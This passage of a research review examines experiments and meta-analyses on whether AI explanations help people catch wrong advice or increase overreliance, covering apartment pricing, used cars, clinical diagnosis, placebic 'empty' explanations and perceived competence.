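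These findings are more favourable to explanations than those of Alufaisan and colleagues, who also studied reoffending. The difference may come from the type of explanation, since a list of contributions includes facts that count against the AI's answer, while a rule gives only facts sufficient to produce it. Asking people for a first answer may also have made them examine each case more carefully. But better-placed trust does not guarantee complementary performance. *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (2021) lists Wang and Yin's experiments among studies in which teams rarely outperformed the AI alone.

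### A visible formula and overpriced apartments

A person can be less accurate than a model on average and still be better on certain cases. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues studied such cases in four experiments with 3,800 online workers. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple model. Some saw only its predicted price, while others also saw its formula, which added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Both groups saw the same predictions. Some versions of the model used only these two features, and others used eight.

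A formula describes how the model works in general rather than explaining a single recommendation, but people can use it to see where each price comes from. On ordinary apartments, following the model would have been better than adjusting its estimates, so the researchers added apartments that the model overpriced. One was an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $1,050,000 for the bathrooms alone, which anyone who read the formula could work out.

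In the first experiment, people who saw the formula stayed closer to the inflated price than people who did not (p = 0.003). The second experiment used prices one-tenth as high, in case participants were unused to New York prices, and had the same result. Both experiments also included a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. For that apartment, people who worked without the model made the best estimates, people who saw only its prediction did worse, and people who also saw the formula did worst.

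This agrees with Bansal and colleagues' finding on beer reviews and the LSAT that information about the AI's reasons can make people worse at correcting its errors. The two studies differ on correct advice. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that, on ordinary apartments, people followed a simple model with a visible formula no more closely than a complex one with a hidden formula. The visible formula therefore increased overreliance on the apartment the model overpriced, without the usual increase in agreement when the model was useful.

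In the third experiment, people estimated every price before they knew that a model would be involved, and seeing the formula no longer made them worse at correcting the price of the three-bathroom apartment (p = 0.85). Making an estimate first may have led them to notice the strange layout. Another possible reason is that the screen reminded them of their own estimate while they gave their final answer, whereas in the first two experiments it had reminded them of their guess at the model's prediction. People who could see the two-feature formula had guessed the prediction more accurately than everyone else, so when the model overpriced an apartment, they may have had a higher number in front of them.

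The fourth experiment removed these guesses, and the formula again made people worse at correcting two overpriced apartments, so the reminder cannot be the whole explanation. Some participants also saw a warning in red that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among them, the formula had no significant effect for either apartment (p = 0.996 and p = 0.10). The researchers conclude that the numbers in the formula probably overwhelmed people and distracted them from the layout. This result fits their account but does not prove it, because the warning also asked people to consider the layout, which would lower their estimates even if they had already noticed it. The formula may also still have had a smaller effect for the more extreme of the two apartments, despite the warning.

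The evidence that people corrected fewer errors is stronger here than in Bansal and colleagues' experiments, because Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues planned the comparison in advance, tested it for significance and found the effect in three of four experiments. But the evidence comes from only a few apartments, all of which had too many bathrooms for one bedroom.

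## Pooled studies and recent trials

The results of a single experiment depend on the reviews, questions or apartments it uses. A meta-analysis combines many experiments, so it is less sensitive to these choices and better able to detect small effects. Two meta-analyses compared people who saw explained recommendations with people who saw recommendations alone: *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) and *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026). *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) studied human-AI teams in general and tested whether explanations made a difference.

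### Three meta-analyses

To combine results from different tasks, researchers convert them to a common scale, the standardised mean difference:

(average score with explanations − average score without) ÷ standard deviation of individual scores.

In the meal-photograph experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, accuracy was 74% with explanations and 68% without. Individual scores had a standard deviation of about 12 points, so the standardised difference was about 0.5 (6 ÷ 12). This is a medium effect by convention, where 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

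| | Results pooled | What they compare | Standardised difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schemmer and colleagues | 11, from 6 papers | Explained and unexplained advice | 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) |
| Haag | 68, with 7,706 people | Explained and unexplained advice | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) |
| Vaccaro and colleagues | 142 with explanations | The team and the better of person or AI alone | −0.25 (−0.43 to −0.06) |
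| Vaccaro and colleagues | 228 without explanations | The team and the better of person or AI alone | −0.21 (−0.41 to −0.01) |

Haag's estimate is statistically significant but very small. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a difference of 0.09 is about one more correct decision in 100. Explained advice had a much larger effect when Haag compared it with no AI help (0.52), so most of the benefit came from the recommendation. Haag (2024) also estimated 0.09 in an earlier version, *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance*, which included about half as many papers and had an interval that just included zero.

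The meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues covers nine papers, but only six of them allowed a comparison between explained and unexplained advice. Schemmer and colleagues counted confidence scores as explanations, and two of their 11 results come from tests of confidence scores alone. This definition also excluded the experiments by Bansal and colleagues from the estimate, because everyone who received AI help in them saw the AI's confidence and so counted as having an explanation. Schemmer and colleagues calculate that the true effect in a new study could plausibly lie anywhere between −0.59 and 0.74, a range that includes substantial harm and substantial benefit.

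Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 results from 106 experiments in 74 papers. On average, human-AI teams did better than people alone (effect size 0.64) but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (−0.23). This shortfall was about the same with and without explanations, with no significant difference. Their test is less direct than Haag's because it compares different experiments, which may also differ in tasks, participants and AI systems. It also did not account for whether participants received outcome feedback, which a later re-analysis of the same data did.

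The relative ability of people and AI mattered far more than explanations. Teams fell well short of the AI alone when the AI was better than people (−0.54), but outperformed either alone when people were better than the AI (0.46). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust their own answer. They advise researchers to focus less on explanations and more on how to divide work between people and AI.

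### Larger gains in weaker studies

Haag also rated the risk that each study's methods had biased its results. He rated it low in 17 of the 33 studies, moderate in 12 and high in four. Researchers commonly left out details about how they assigned people to groups, or excluded participants after the experiment had begun.

The estimated benefit of explanations was 0.05 in low-risk studies, 0.11 in moderate-risk studies and 0.28 in high-risk studies, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.02). Without the high-risk studies, the overall estimate fell to 0.07 and was no longer significant (p = 0.06). There were only four high-risk studies, and they may have differed from the rest in other ways, such as their tasks. Still, the true average benefit is probably even smaller than 0.09.

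The type of explanation did not account for the variation. Haag's estimates were 0.11 for feature-based explanations, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, and the differences could easily be due to chance. He suspects that how well an explanation fits the task matters more than its type, but he did not measure fit.

### How a small average can hide large effects

All three meta-analyses pool people's overall performance. None pools how often people accepted wrong advice, so they cannot show whether explanations increase overreliance.

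Suppose an AI is right on 75% of yes-or-no questions. An explanation makes people accept right advice 4 percentage points more often and wrong advice 12 points more often. The change in accuracy is

0.75 × 4 − 0.25 × 12 = 0.

An explanation with the reverse effects would also leave accuracy unchanged. A meta-analysis of accuracy would show no effect for either explanation, even though one made people much worse at catching errors and the other made them much better.

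Averaging over experiments can also hide effects because blind deference helps only where the AI is better than its users. The pooled result therefore depends partly on how often researchers tested such an AI. In Vaccaro and colleagues' data, the AI was better in 249 of 370 results. If Haag's studies were similar, slightly more acceptance of all advice, right or wrong, would be enough to produce his small positive average, but so would a slight improvement in users' ability to tell right advice from wrong.

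In some of the pooled experiments, people's behaviour changed in ways that accuracy alone does not show. Schemmer and colleagues describe an experiment by van der Waa and colleagues in which people chose insulin doses for diabetes. Explanations did not significantly change accuracy, but people agreed with the AI more often when they saw explanations, whether or not the AI was right. In an experiment by Carton and colleagues, people judged whether online comments were toxic. Highlighting the toxic passages did not change accuracy much, but people tended to miss more toxic comments and wrongly flag fewer harmless ones. They may have paid less attention to text that was not highlighted.

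### Used-car prices and richer displays

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, a 2026 experiment, reports acceptance of right and wrong advice separately. Its 240 participants lived in Germany or Austria and had bought or evaluated used cars, though not professionally. Each judged from photographs and a list of specifications whether the asking prices of 16 cars were reasonable or too high. The cars came from a German sales website, and three automotive experts determined the right answers.

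The researchers asked the language model GPT-5.1 for three separate verdicts on each car, one from the photographs, one from the specifications and one from both. They used the verdict based on both as the AI's recommendation and selected cars so that it was right 75% of the time. Sixty people saw each version of the display. Participants saw the advice immediately, had to spend at least 20 seconds on each car and did not learn whether they were right.

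| Display | Accuracy | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 61.8% | 68% | 56% |
| With the two separate verdicts | 63.1% | 72% | 64% |
| With a written explanation | 63.9% | 72% | 60% |
| With separate verdicts and explanations for each | 66.9% | 77% | 65% |

The richest display raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points over the plainest one (p = 0.011). In a yes-or-no task, accuracy is the same as the share of decisions with appropriate reliance, so by that measure the display was a success. But people also accepted 9.2 points more of the recommendations overall. If this increase had been the same for right and wrong advice, accuracy would have risen by

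9.2 × (0.75 − 0.25) = 4.6 points.

Better discrimination can therefore account for only about half a point of the improvement. Even with the richest display, participants would have been more accurate if they had accepted every recommendation.

The rise in overreliance is less certain than the rise in accuracy. Each person saw only four wrong recommendations, and acceptance of wrong advice did not differ detectably between the four displays (p = 0.218). The clearest evidence of harm is that, across the versions with and without written explanations, showing the separate verdicts raised acceptance of wrong advice from 58% to 64% (p = 0.040). Written explanations did not detectably raise it.

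When the two separate verdicts on a car agreed, showing them raised acceptance of right advice from 71% to 80% and of wrong advice from 63% to 75%. When the verdicts disagreed, showing them had almost no effect. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the recommendation was right 75% of the time in both cases, so agreement was no evidence of a correct answer. Participants may have treated the verdicts as independent opinions, although both came from the same model. In ordinary use, agreement may well be a sign of accuracy, and relying on it would then be more sensible than it was here.

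### Doctors and data scientists

Professionals might use explanations better because they know what a good reason looks like in their field. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023) with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were to have caused it. They judged two patients without AI and others with predictions from either a standard model or one the researchers had deliberately biased. About half also saw explanations, which highlighted the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced the model.

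Without AI, clinicians were right 73% of the time. The table shows how the AI's predictions changed their accuracy.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations showed the model was using irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. This gave clinicians a chance to notice the bias, but their accuracy with the biased model was only 2.3 percentage points higher with explanations than without, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7 points lower to 7.2 points higher.

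This result counts against explanations as a safeguard, but it does not support the claim that they increase overreliance. If explanations had simply made clinicians accept more advice, accuracy with the biased model should have fallen further than it did without them, but it fell slightly less. The wrong predictions alone caused most of the drop. The explanations may also have been hard to interpret, since a highlighted region shows which part of the image influenced the prediction but not how.

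More recent evidence on accuracy is similar. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time working alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw which parts of the image had influenced it. The last increase was not statistically significant, and because the neurosurgeons always saw the explanation last, it could have come from practice or another look at the scan. The review rated only eight of its studies, or 15.7%, as having a low risk of bias.

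Some medical studies cannot detect overreliance. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) included only cases in which the AI's advice was correct, so anything that raised acceptance also raised accuracy, even if it would have led people to accept wrong advice too. The researchers acknowledge this limitation and recommend testing wrong advice as well.

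Technical knowledge does not guarantee careful use either. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, observed 11 data scientists at work and surveyed another 197 to find out whether two tools helped them uncover common problems with data and models. The tools show how a model's inputs affect its predictions. Many participants trusted the tools too much or misused them, and few could accurately describe what the tools' graphs showed. The study weakens the assumption that only people who know nothing about machine learning over-rely on explanations, though it does not measure overreliance as defined here, because participants were inspecting a model rather than deciding whether to accept its advice.

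### Who takes part and what they do

Much of the evidence comes from crowd workers. They account for 164 of the 370 results that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, and most participants in the studies of appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. Crowd workers often lack the knowledge to check an explanation and lose little by accepting a wrong answer. Professionals have more knowledge and more at stake, but they may have less time for each case. The few trials with professionals do not show which difference matters more, and most of them tested highlighted medical images, so they provide little evidence about written arguments.

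Sessions are also short. Participants in the used-car experiment took a median of 17 minutes, and some experiments in Vaccaro and colleagues' data measured accuracy on as few as 15 items. Someone who uses a system for months will see many more of its errors. They may learn which explanations to distrust, or they may stop reading explanations because the advice is usually right. Researchers cannot tell from one short session which of these will happen.

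Almost all the pooled results come from tasks with a fixed set of answers or a single number to estimate. Haag included only classification tasks, as did Schemmer and colleagues, and 336 of the 370 results in Vaccaro and colleagues' data come from decision tasks. Teams did better on the open-ended tasks, such as writing, that produced the other 34 results, but that comparison was not about explanations. The same meta-analysis stops in June 2023, so it covers little of the period in which language models have written fluent reasons for their answers. Its finding that explanations make no difference on average applies mainly to highlights, feature weights and similar displays, and people may respond differently to a persuasive paragraph.

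## Explanations that carry no information

An explanation could raise acceptance because of its content or merely because it is there. To find out which, researchers compare three groups. One sees only a recommendation, another sees it with a real explanation, and the third sees it with a placebic explanation, which has the form of a reason but conveys no information, such as "we recommend this because the algorithm calculated it". If the placebic explanation raises acceptance as much as the real one, the real one's content made no difference, but if only the real one raises acceptance, people must be responding to its content.

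### Requests at a copying machine

*The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978) describes an experiment on favours between strangers. Experimenters approached 120 people who were about to use a copying machine at the City University of New York and asked to go first. Some people heard only the request, while others also heard an empty reason ("because I have to make copies") or a real one ("because I'm in a rush"). Everyone at a copier has to make copies, so the empty reason gave them no information. The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the person approached, and large if the experimenter had more.

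| People who agreed | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60% (9 of 15) | 93% (14 of 15) | 94% (15 of 16) |
| Large favour | 24% (6 of 25) | 24% (6 of 25) | 42% (10 of 24) |

Langer and colleagues think people were following a habit of saying yes when someone asks for a small favour and gives a reason. A large favour prompts people to think about the reason, and an empty one then no longer persuades them.

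This famous result comes from small samples. For small favours, the empty reason raised agreement by 33 points, which amounts to five more people saying yes. In *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), the statistician Andrew Gelman calculates that this effect has a standard error of 14 points, so it is only just distinguishable from chance. Across small and large favours together, 37.5% agreed without a reason, 50% with the empty reason and 62.5% with the real one. The 12.5-point gain from the empty reason has a standard error of 11 points. The evidence that the empty reason works better for small favours than for large ones is also weak (a difference of 33 points, with a standard error of 19).

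Folkes (1985) challenged Langer and colleagues' result in *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, which describes four studies. If people ignore the content of a reason, a bad reason should work as well as a good one. But in the first study, with 82 people at copying machines, fewer agreed when the experimenter said "because I don't want to wait" than when the experimenter claimed to feel really sick. Two further studies at copiers, with 42 and 96 people, did not replicate the original result. Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not, which is a much weaker claim than people usually draw from their experiment.

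Folkes used different wording, so her studies were only a partial replication. Gelman searched for other replications and found none. The open-science network FORRT lists replication attempts for 64 studies in *Studies published in the 1970s*, but the copier experiment is not among them. A replication may exist elsewhere, but the original result is too uncertain to settle how people respond to empty reasons from an AI.

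### A nutrition app that recommended salad

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, applied the copier design to an AI. They asked 30 people with a background in IT to use a nutrition app to plan meals for their mother, who wanted to lose a few kilograms. She liked salad least and preferred to eat something else if this did not affect the result too much. For lunch, the app recommended a salad and offered two alternatives.

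Ten people saw no explanations, ten saw empty ones and ten saw real ones. For example, when the app asked for personal data, the empty explanation was "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." The real one was that the algorithm would use the details to work out calorie needs and nutritional values. The real explanations also included how certain the system was of a recommendation.

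Participants then rated several statements about trust from 1 to 5. For "I trust the algorithm and its recommendations", the median was 3 without explanations, 4 with empty ones and 5 with real ones. On the other trust statements, the groups with empty and real explanations had the same median, usually one point higher than that of the group without explanations.

None of the ten people without explanations chose the salad, and all of them gave the mother's dislike of it as the reason. Four of the ten people with empty explanations chose it, as did four of the ten with real ones. Eiband and colleagues report no significance tests because the groups were so small. If empty explanations had no effect, a gap of at least four people between two groups of ten would still occur about 9% of the time.

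The empty explanation also contained a promise about the outcome. The full wording was that people would "reach the best result with the recommendation since it was calculated by the algorithm". The four people who chose the salad said they wanted the best possible result for the mother, so the promise may have persuaded them rather than the empty reason. The experiment shows people giving the app's advice more weight than a stated preference. This is not overreliance as defined here, because the salad was not a wrong answer.

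### Recommended maths exercises

Ooge, Kato and Verbert (2022), in *Explaining Recommendations in E-Learning*, used an explanation that was more clearly empty. They studied 37 high-school students on Wiski, a website for practising mathematics. After each of five exercises, the site recommended three more, and students could choose one of these or return to the full list. One group read that an exercise was recommended "because this is what Wiski's algorithm calculated". Another group saw a real explanation, with an estimate of how many attempts the student would need and the number their peers had needed. The third group saw only the recommendations.

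The empty explanation did not detectably raise any of the trust ratings. Students who saw it gave the site the lowest median scores of the three groups for competence and integrity, although the differences from the group without explanations could easily be due to chance. Yet they accepted more recommendations than students who saw no explanation (p = 0.039). Among experiments with a purely empty reason, this is the closest match to the copier result, but the evidence is weak. The groups had only 12 or 13 students, and the researchers used a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the expected direction. A two-sided test would have given a p-value of about 0.08.

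Students' comments suggest that their reactions varied. One complained that the site "just says calculated by the algorithm", while another wrote that they trusted the exercise because the algorithm had recommended it. The stakes were low, since a badly chosen exercise wastes only a few minutes.

### Misleading reasons for random predictions

*Explaining the Unexplainable* (Sadeghi, Pöttgen and colleagues, 2024) tested explanations that sounded informative but had nothing to do with how the system reached its answer. The 162 participants judged whether a person had a high risk of stroke, whether it would rain the next day or whether water was safe to drink. They answered first, then saw a prediction from a system called SAL3 and could change their answer. SAL3 was a random classifier, and the researchers selected the cases so that it was right exactly half the time.

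Another algorithm then searched the data for evidence to support each random prediction. In one example, it justified a prediction of low stroke risk by stating that 86.36% of people with similar values were also at low risk. If fewer than 60% of similar cases matched the prediction, the algorithm left out the percentage and listed facts that would have to differ for the prediction to change.

In the 473 cases where participants first disagreed with SAL3, the odds that they switched to its answer were 2.18 times as high with explanations as without (95% confidence interval 1.04 to 4.56). With explanations, participants were also more confident in their final answers and reported more trust in the system. The estimated rate of switching rose from about 71% to 87% among people who had no confidence in their first answer, and from about 10% to 14% among those who were fully confident. The researchers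 had predicted a larger effect on less confident people but found no significant evidence of this.

Following SAL3 was no better than tossing a coin, so this is direct evidence that explanations can make people defer to a worthless adviser. It is weaker evidence that people defer merely because they are given a reason, because the percentages came from real data, and a person who knows little about strokes might sensibly give weight to what happened to similar people. The algorithm misled participants partly by leaving out information, such as how many similar people it had found.

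People also follow worthless advice when it comes with no explanation. *Right, No Matter Why* (Sergeeva, Sergeeva and colleagues, 2023) asked 300 people to rate how likely ten health claims were to be true, before and after seeing the verdict of an AI that was right half the time. Some participants saw only the verdict, while others also saw either a plausible argument or a poor one that was vague, irrelevant or in support of a different conclusion. The verdict alone moved more than half of people towards the AI's answer. The kind of explanation also affected how often people accepted the advice, but often by less than the verdict itself did.

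### Bogus reasons that did not increase switching

In *My, my, how can I resist you?* (2023), Spillner, Ringe and colleagues found no such increase in switching. Their 80 participants read lyrics and heard 20-second clips of ten old songs from the Eurovision Song Contest, and guessed whether each had finished first or last. They then saw predictions from a simulated AI that was right half the time. With each prediction, 40 of them also saw what the researchers call a bogus explanation. The researchers picked a line of the lyrics at random and asked ChatGPT to explain the prediction as if that line had influenced it most.

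Seven of the 40 people with explanations switched to the AI's answer at least once, compared with ten of the 40 without them. On average, both groups switched in 8% of the cases where the AI disagreed with them. People with explanations still reported slightly more trust in the AI, with a median of −0.22 against −0.55 on a scale from −2 to 2. These findings are tentative because the differences in switching were not significant and only 31 of the 80 people completed the trust questionnaire.

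The group with explanations also had less reason to switch. Before seeing any advice, they had spent longer on their answers than the other group and got more of them right (70% against 63%). Switching was so rare that the experiment could hardly have detected a moderate effect in either direction. The experiment does show that a fluent explanation does not always persuade. Most people who commented on the explanations found them at least somewhat plausible, but several added that the AI did not have enough information to judge a song. None of them pointed out that some explanations mentioned the singer's delivery, which the AI had supposedly never heard.

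### Highlights that made the AI seem worse

A meaningless explanation can also lower people's opinion of a system. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019), 60 students saw 40 pictures of cats and dogs with labels from a simulated AI, which was right either 70% or 95% of the time. Some students saw no explanation, some saw highlights on useful features such as ears and snouts, and others saw highlights on useless areas such as background trees and patches of fur.

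Afterwards, students predicted whether the AI would correctly label each of 50 new pictures. Those who had seen the useless highlights expected more errors than those who had seen useful highlights (p < 0.01) or none (p < 0.001), although all had watched the AI perform equally well. Students who had seen useful highlights did not expect detectably fewer errors than those who had seen none.

The nonsense was easy to notice in this experiment because anyone can see what distinguishes a cat from a dog, and students had to rate how well each highlight explained the label. Unlike "because I have to make copies", the useless highlights also carried some information. If an AI seems to recognise dogs by the trees behind them, people have reason to expect mistakes on new pictures. The experiment also did not measure acceptance of advice, since students did not need any to recognise the animals.

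Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert, in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), found a similar pattern with classifiers that were 97%, 76% and 3% accurate. Explanations did not raise reported trust in any of them. Random explanations lowered trust in the 76% classifier, while faithful explanations, which reflected its workings, did not lower it significantly. People's behaviour also showed the most signs of trust when the explanations were faithful and the most signs of mistrust when they were random. For the 3% classifier, explanations made no clear difference, presumably because its errors were so obvious.

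In Lai and Tan's experiment on hotel reviews, by contrast, random highlights raised acceptance. Participants could barely tell fake reviews from genuine ones, so they had little basis for noticing that the highlighted words were irrelevant.

### Stakes, obvious nonsense and choice of measure

Of these possible conditions, how easily people can spot nonsense has the best support. Poor explanations raised acceptance on hotel reviews and on predictions of strokes, rain and water quality, where people could not easily check the answer. They lowered opinions of the AI on pictures of cats and dogs, which are easy to check. Sadeghi and colleagues propose this difference as a reason for conflicting results in the field, but they tested only tasks that are hard to check. The evidence therefore comes from comparing studies that also differ in many other ways. The Eurovision study fits less well, because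 its participants ignored most of the advice even though they could not check the answers.

There is less evidence on whether the stakes matter. Only the copier experiment compared small and large requests, and its result is very uncertain. Eiband and colleagues deliberately chose an everyday task with little risk, and they suggest testing medical decisions next. Until someone does, it is a guess that people would recognize an empty reason when a mistake would be serious.

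In two of these studies, reported trust and acceptance of advice also did not increase together, though the evidence for both findings is weak. The students on Wiski accepted more recommendations but did not report more trust. The Eurovision participants reported more trust, but they followed the advice no more often.

It may also matter whether the reason comes from a person. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) describes an experiment by Liu in which empty explanations raised trust when people thought a human had made the decision, but not when they thought a machine had. Lee and colleagues found a similar difference for decisions to remove online content: empty explanations made human moderators seem less biased but did not do so for AI moderators. These results are a reason to be cautious about applying the copier result to AI. But *Beyond Satisfaction* also cites an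 experiment by Pias and colleagues in which empty explanations strongly increased agreement with an AI classifier.

### The empty explanation as a control

Most experiments compare explained advice only with unexplained advice, which mixes the effect of an explanation's content with the effect of its presence. Eiband and colleagues recommend adding a group that sees an empty explanation, much as drug trials use a placebo. The total effect then splits into two parts:

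real − none = (real − empty) + (empty − none).

A reason can raise agreement through its content or simply by being present. For small favours at the copier, the real reason raised agreement by 34 percentage points, 33 of them because a reason was given at all and one because of its content. For large favours, it raised agreement by 18 points, all because of its content.

The split matters most when researchers apply it separately to right and wrong advice. Suppose an experiment had these results:

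| | No explanation | Empty explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 70% | 80% | 82% |
| Wrong advice accepted | 50% | 60% | 54% |

The real explanation raises overreliance by four points compared with no explanation, but lowers it by six points compared with the empty one. Its content therefore helps people catch errors, and the harm comes from the presence of an explanation. A designer who knew this would keep the content and look for a less persuasive way to present it. Without the middle column, the real explanation would be hard to distinguish from one with useless content.

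An empty explanation works as a control only if people do not react to its emptiness. If they notice it and feel dismissed, acceptance in that group falls, and the real explanation looks better than it is. Ooge and colleagues recommend the control because it reveals how critically people read explanations, but their students' low integrity ratings show the risk. Because of this risk, they reject Eiband and colleagues' suggestion that apps might display empty explanations until they have enough data for real ones. If researchers also keep a group without explanations, they can see whether the empty version raised or lowered acceptance.

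An empty sentence is also usually shorter than a real explanation, so the two differ in more than content. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) describes how to avoid this by giving each case an explanation written for another case. The length and style stay the same on average, but the content no longer fits. However, people may notice that an explanation describes the wrong case.

Even a well-designed control is of little use if researchers only ask whether people liked the explanation. Shymanski and colleagues had 189 people practise choosing the best age to claim US retirement benefits. After each practice question, all three groups saw the correct answer; one group also saw a useful explanation, and another saw an empty one. On a later test without help, people who had seen useful explanations made smaller errors than those who had seen empty ones (p = 0.0025), while empty explanations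 were no better than none. Yet participants rated the useful and empty explanations as equally satisfying.

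## How an explanation changes judgments of the AI's competence

An explanation may raise acceptance by acting as a competence cue, which people take as a sign of the AI's ability without checking the particular answer. This account is right only if explanations make the AI seem more competent and people accept more advice from an AI that seems more competent. Experiments in which empty explanations raise acceptance fit the account but don't prove it, because people might follow a reason without thinking better of the AI that gave it.

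### Explanations and perceived ability

In *The Illusion of Competence*, Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024) tested whether explanations help people notice what an AI cannot do. They used systems that answer questions about pictures and give a reason for each answer. For half of the items, the researchers secretly gave the system a greyscale version of the picture, while participants saw it in colour. Asked which season a picture showed, one system answered "summer" from the colour version and "fall" from the greyscale version. Its reason for "fall" was that "the trees are green and the grass is dry", although the greyscale version contained no green.

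The researchers selected items that the systems got right in colour and wrong in greyscale. Eighty people rated the systems after seeing only the answers, and another 80 rated them after seeing the explanations as well. The table shows ratings from 1 to 5, averaged over the systems and picture sets.

| Rated ability | Wrong answers, no explanation | Wrong answers, explanation | Right answers, no explanation | Right answers, explanation |
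|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall competence | 1.7 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 4.3 |
| Recognising colours | 1.7 | 2.2 | 4.5 | 4.4 |
| Recognising shapes | 2.2 | 2.8 | 4.4 | 4.4 |

When the answers were wrong, explanations raised all the ratings. Some of the increase may be reasonable, since the systems could still detect shapes in greyscale and an explanation might show that. But people also gave higher ratings for recognising colours, the one ability the systems had lost, even though they thought the explanations for wrong answers fitted the pictures badly (about 1.8 out of 5).

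Sieker and colleagues conclude that explanations make a system seem more competent regardless of how well it performs. Their averages support this only for wrong answers. For right answers, explanations slightly lowered perceived competence, mainly because of one system that wrote poorer explanations. Competence ratings were also near the bottom of the scale for wrong answers and near the top for right ones, so any added information was likely to move both towards the middle.

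People marked 88% of the AI's wrong answers as wrong without explanations and 90% with explanations, so the higher competence ratings did not make them believe the wrong answers. An impression of competence had little chance to affect their judgments because anyone could check the answers by looking at the picture.

People may also see intelligence in an explanation they cannot understand. *Explainability Pitfalls* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2021) describes an experiment in which people watched videos of three robots crossing a field of boulders and lava to fetch food. The robots behaved identically, but two "thought out loud" in sentences and the third only in numbers. The numbers were the robot's estimates of how good each possible move was, but participants did not know this or which number belonged to which move.

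Participants with a background in AI found the robot that explained itself with numbers the hardest to understand, yet they rated it as more intelligent. One said that maths had "an aura of intelligence". Many expected to be able to use the numbers later, although the numbers could not have shown why the robot preferred a move. Participants without a background in AI saw the numbers as a sign of intelligence because they could not understand them. These comments show how an explanation can make an AI seem capable without informing anyone. However, every robot gave some explanation, so the study compares only kinds of explanation. Participants also had no advice to accept or reject.

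### A rationale that people noticed but did not credit

A larger experiment found no such effect. Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, showed 270 Reddit users a page with a post about COVID-19 vaccines and an AI assistant beside it. The assistant summarised the post, and for some participants it also added topic tags and a fact-check. About half of the participants saw a panel headed "Why this analysis", which gave a brief reason for the output.

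Of the people who had this panel, 75.4% later reported that the assistant had given an explanation, compared with about 10% of those without it. But the panel had almost no effect on how intelligent the assistant seemed (a standardised effect of −0.018, p = 0.77) or on trust in its ability (0.033, p = 0.60). Given the precision of the first estimate, an increase in perceived intelligence of more than about a fifth of a standard deviation is unlikely.

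So people can notice an explanation without drawing conclusions from it about the AI's competence. The setting may have made such conclusions less likely, because the output was accurate and participants already rated the assistant's intelligence at 3.84 out of 5 on average. They also saw it only once and had no decision to make, so the experiment cannot show whether the panel would have changed their reliance on the assistant.

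### More reliance without higher competence ratings

In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026) measured both perceived competence and behaviour. Their 218 participants read the CVs of six applicants for a job as an insurance and finance clerk, and an algorithm's estimate of how well each applicant suited it. Three estimates were accurate and three were 40% too low. Participants then gave their own estimates.

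Half of the participants also saw a bar chart showing how five facts, such as grades and English skills, affected the algorithm's estimate. When the estimate was too low, the bars were also too low. In one chart, an applicant's final grade counted strongly against them, although the CV showed that it was above average. Comparing the chart with the CV should therefore have exposed the mistake.

People with charts stayed closer to the wrong estimates than people without charts (p = 0.003). The charts made no detectable difference when the estimates were accurate. This is a partial form of overreliance, but the result comes from an exploratory analysis and needs replication.

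The charts did not make the algorithm seem more competent. Seeing charts had a correlation of −0.04 with both rated competence and trust. People did rate the algorithm as more competent after accurate estimates than after wrong ones (2.89 against 2.71 out of 5), so the competence questions could detect differences. The charts did make people feel that they understood the algorithm better (3.04 against 2.58).

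Hunsicker and colleagues suggest that this feeling of understanding may have been enough to keep people near the wrong estimates. They also suggest that people saw the charts as a sign of openness, which the competence questions did not cover. They tested neither idea. The low bars may also have made a low estimate look justified. Whatever the reason, overreliance increased without the rise in perceived competence that the competence-cue account requires.

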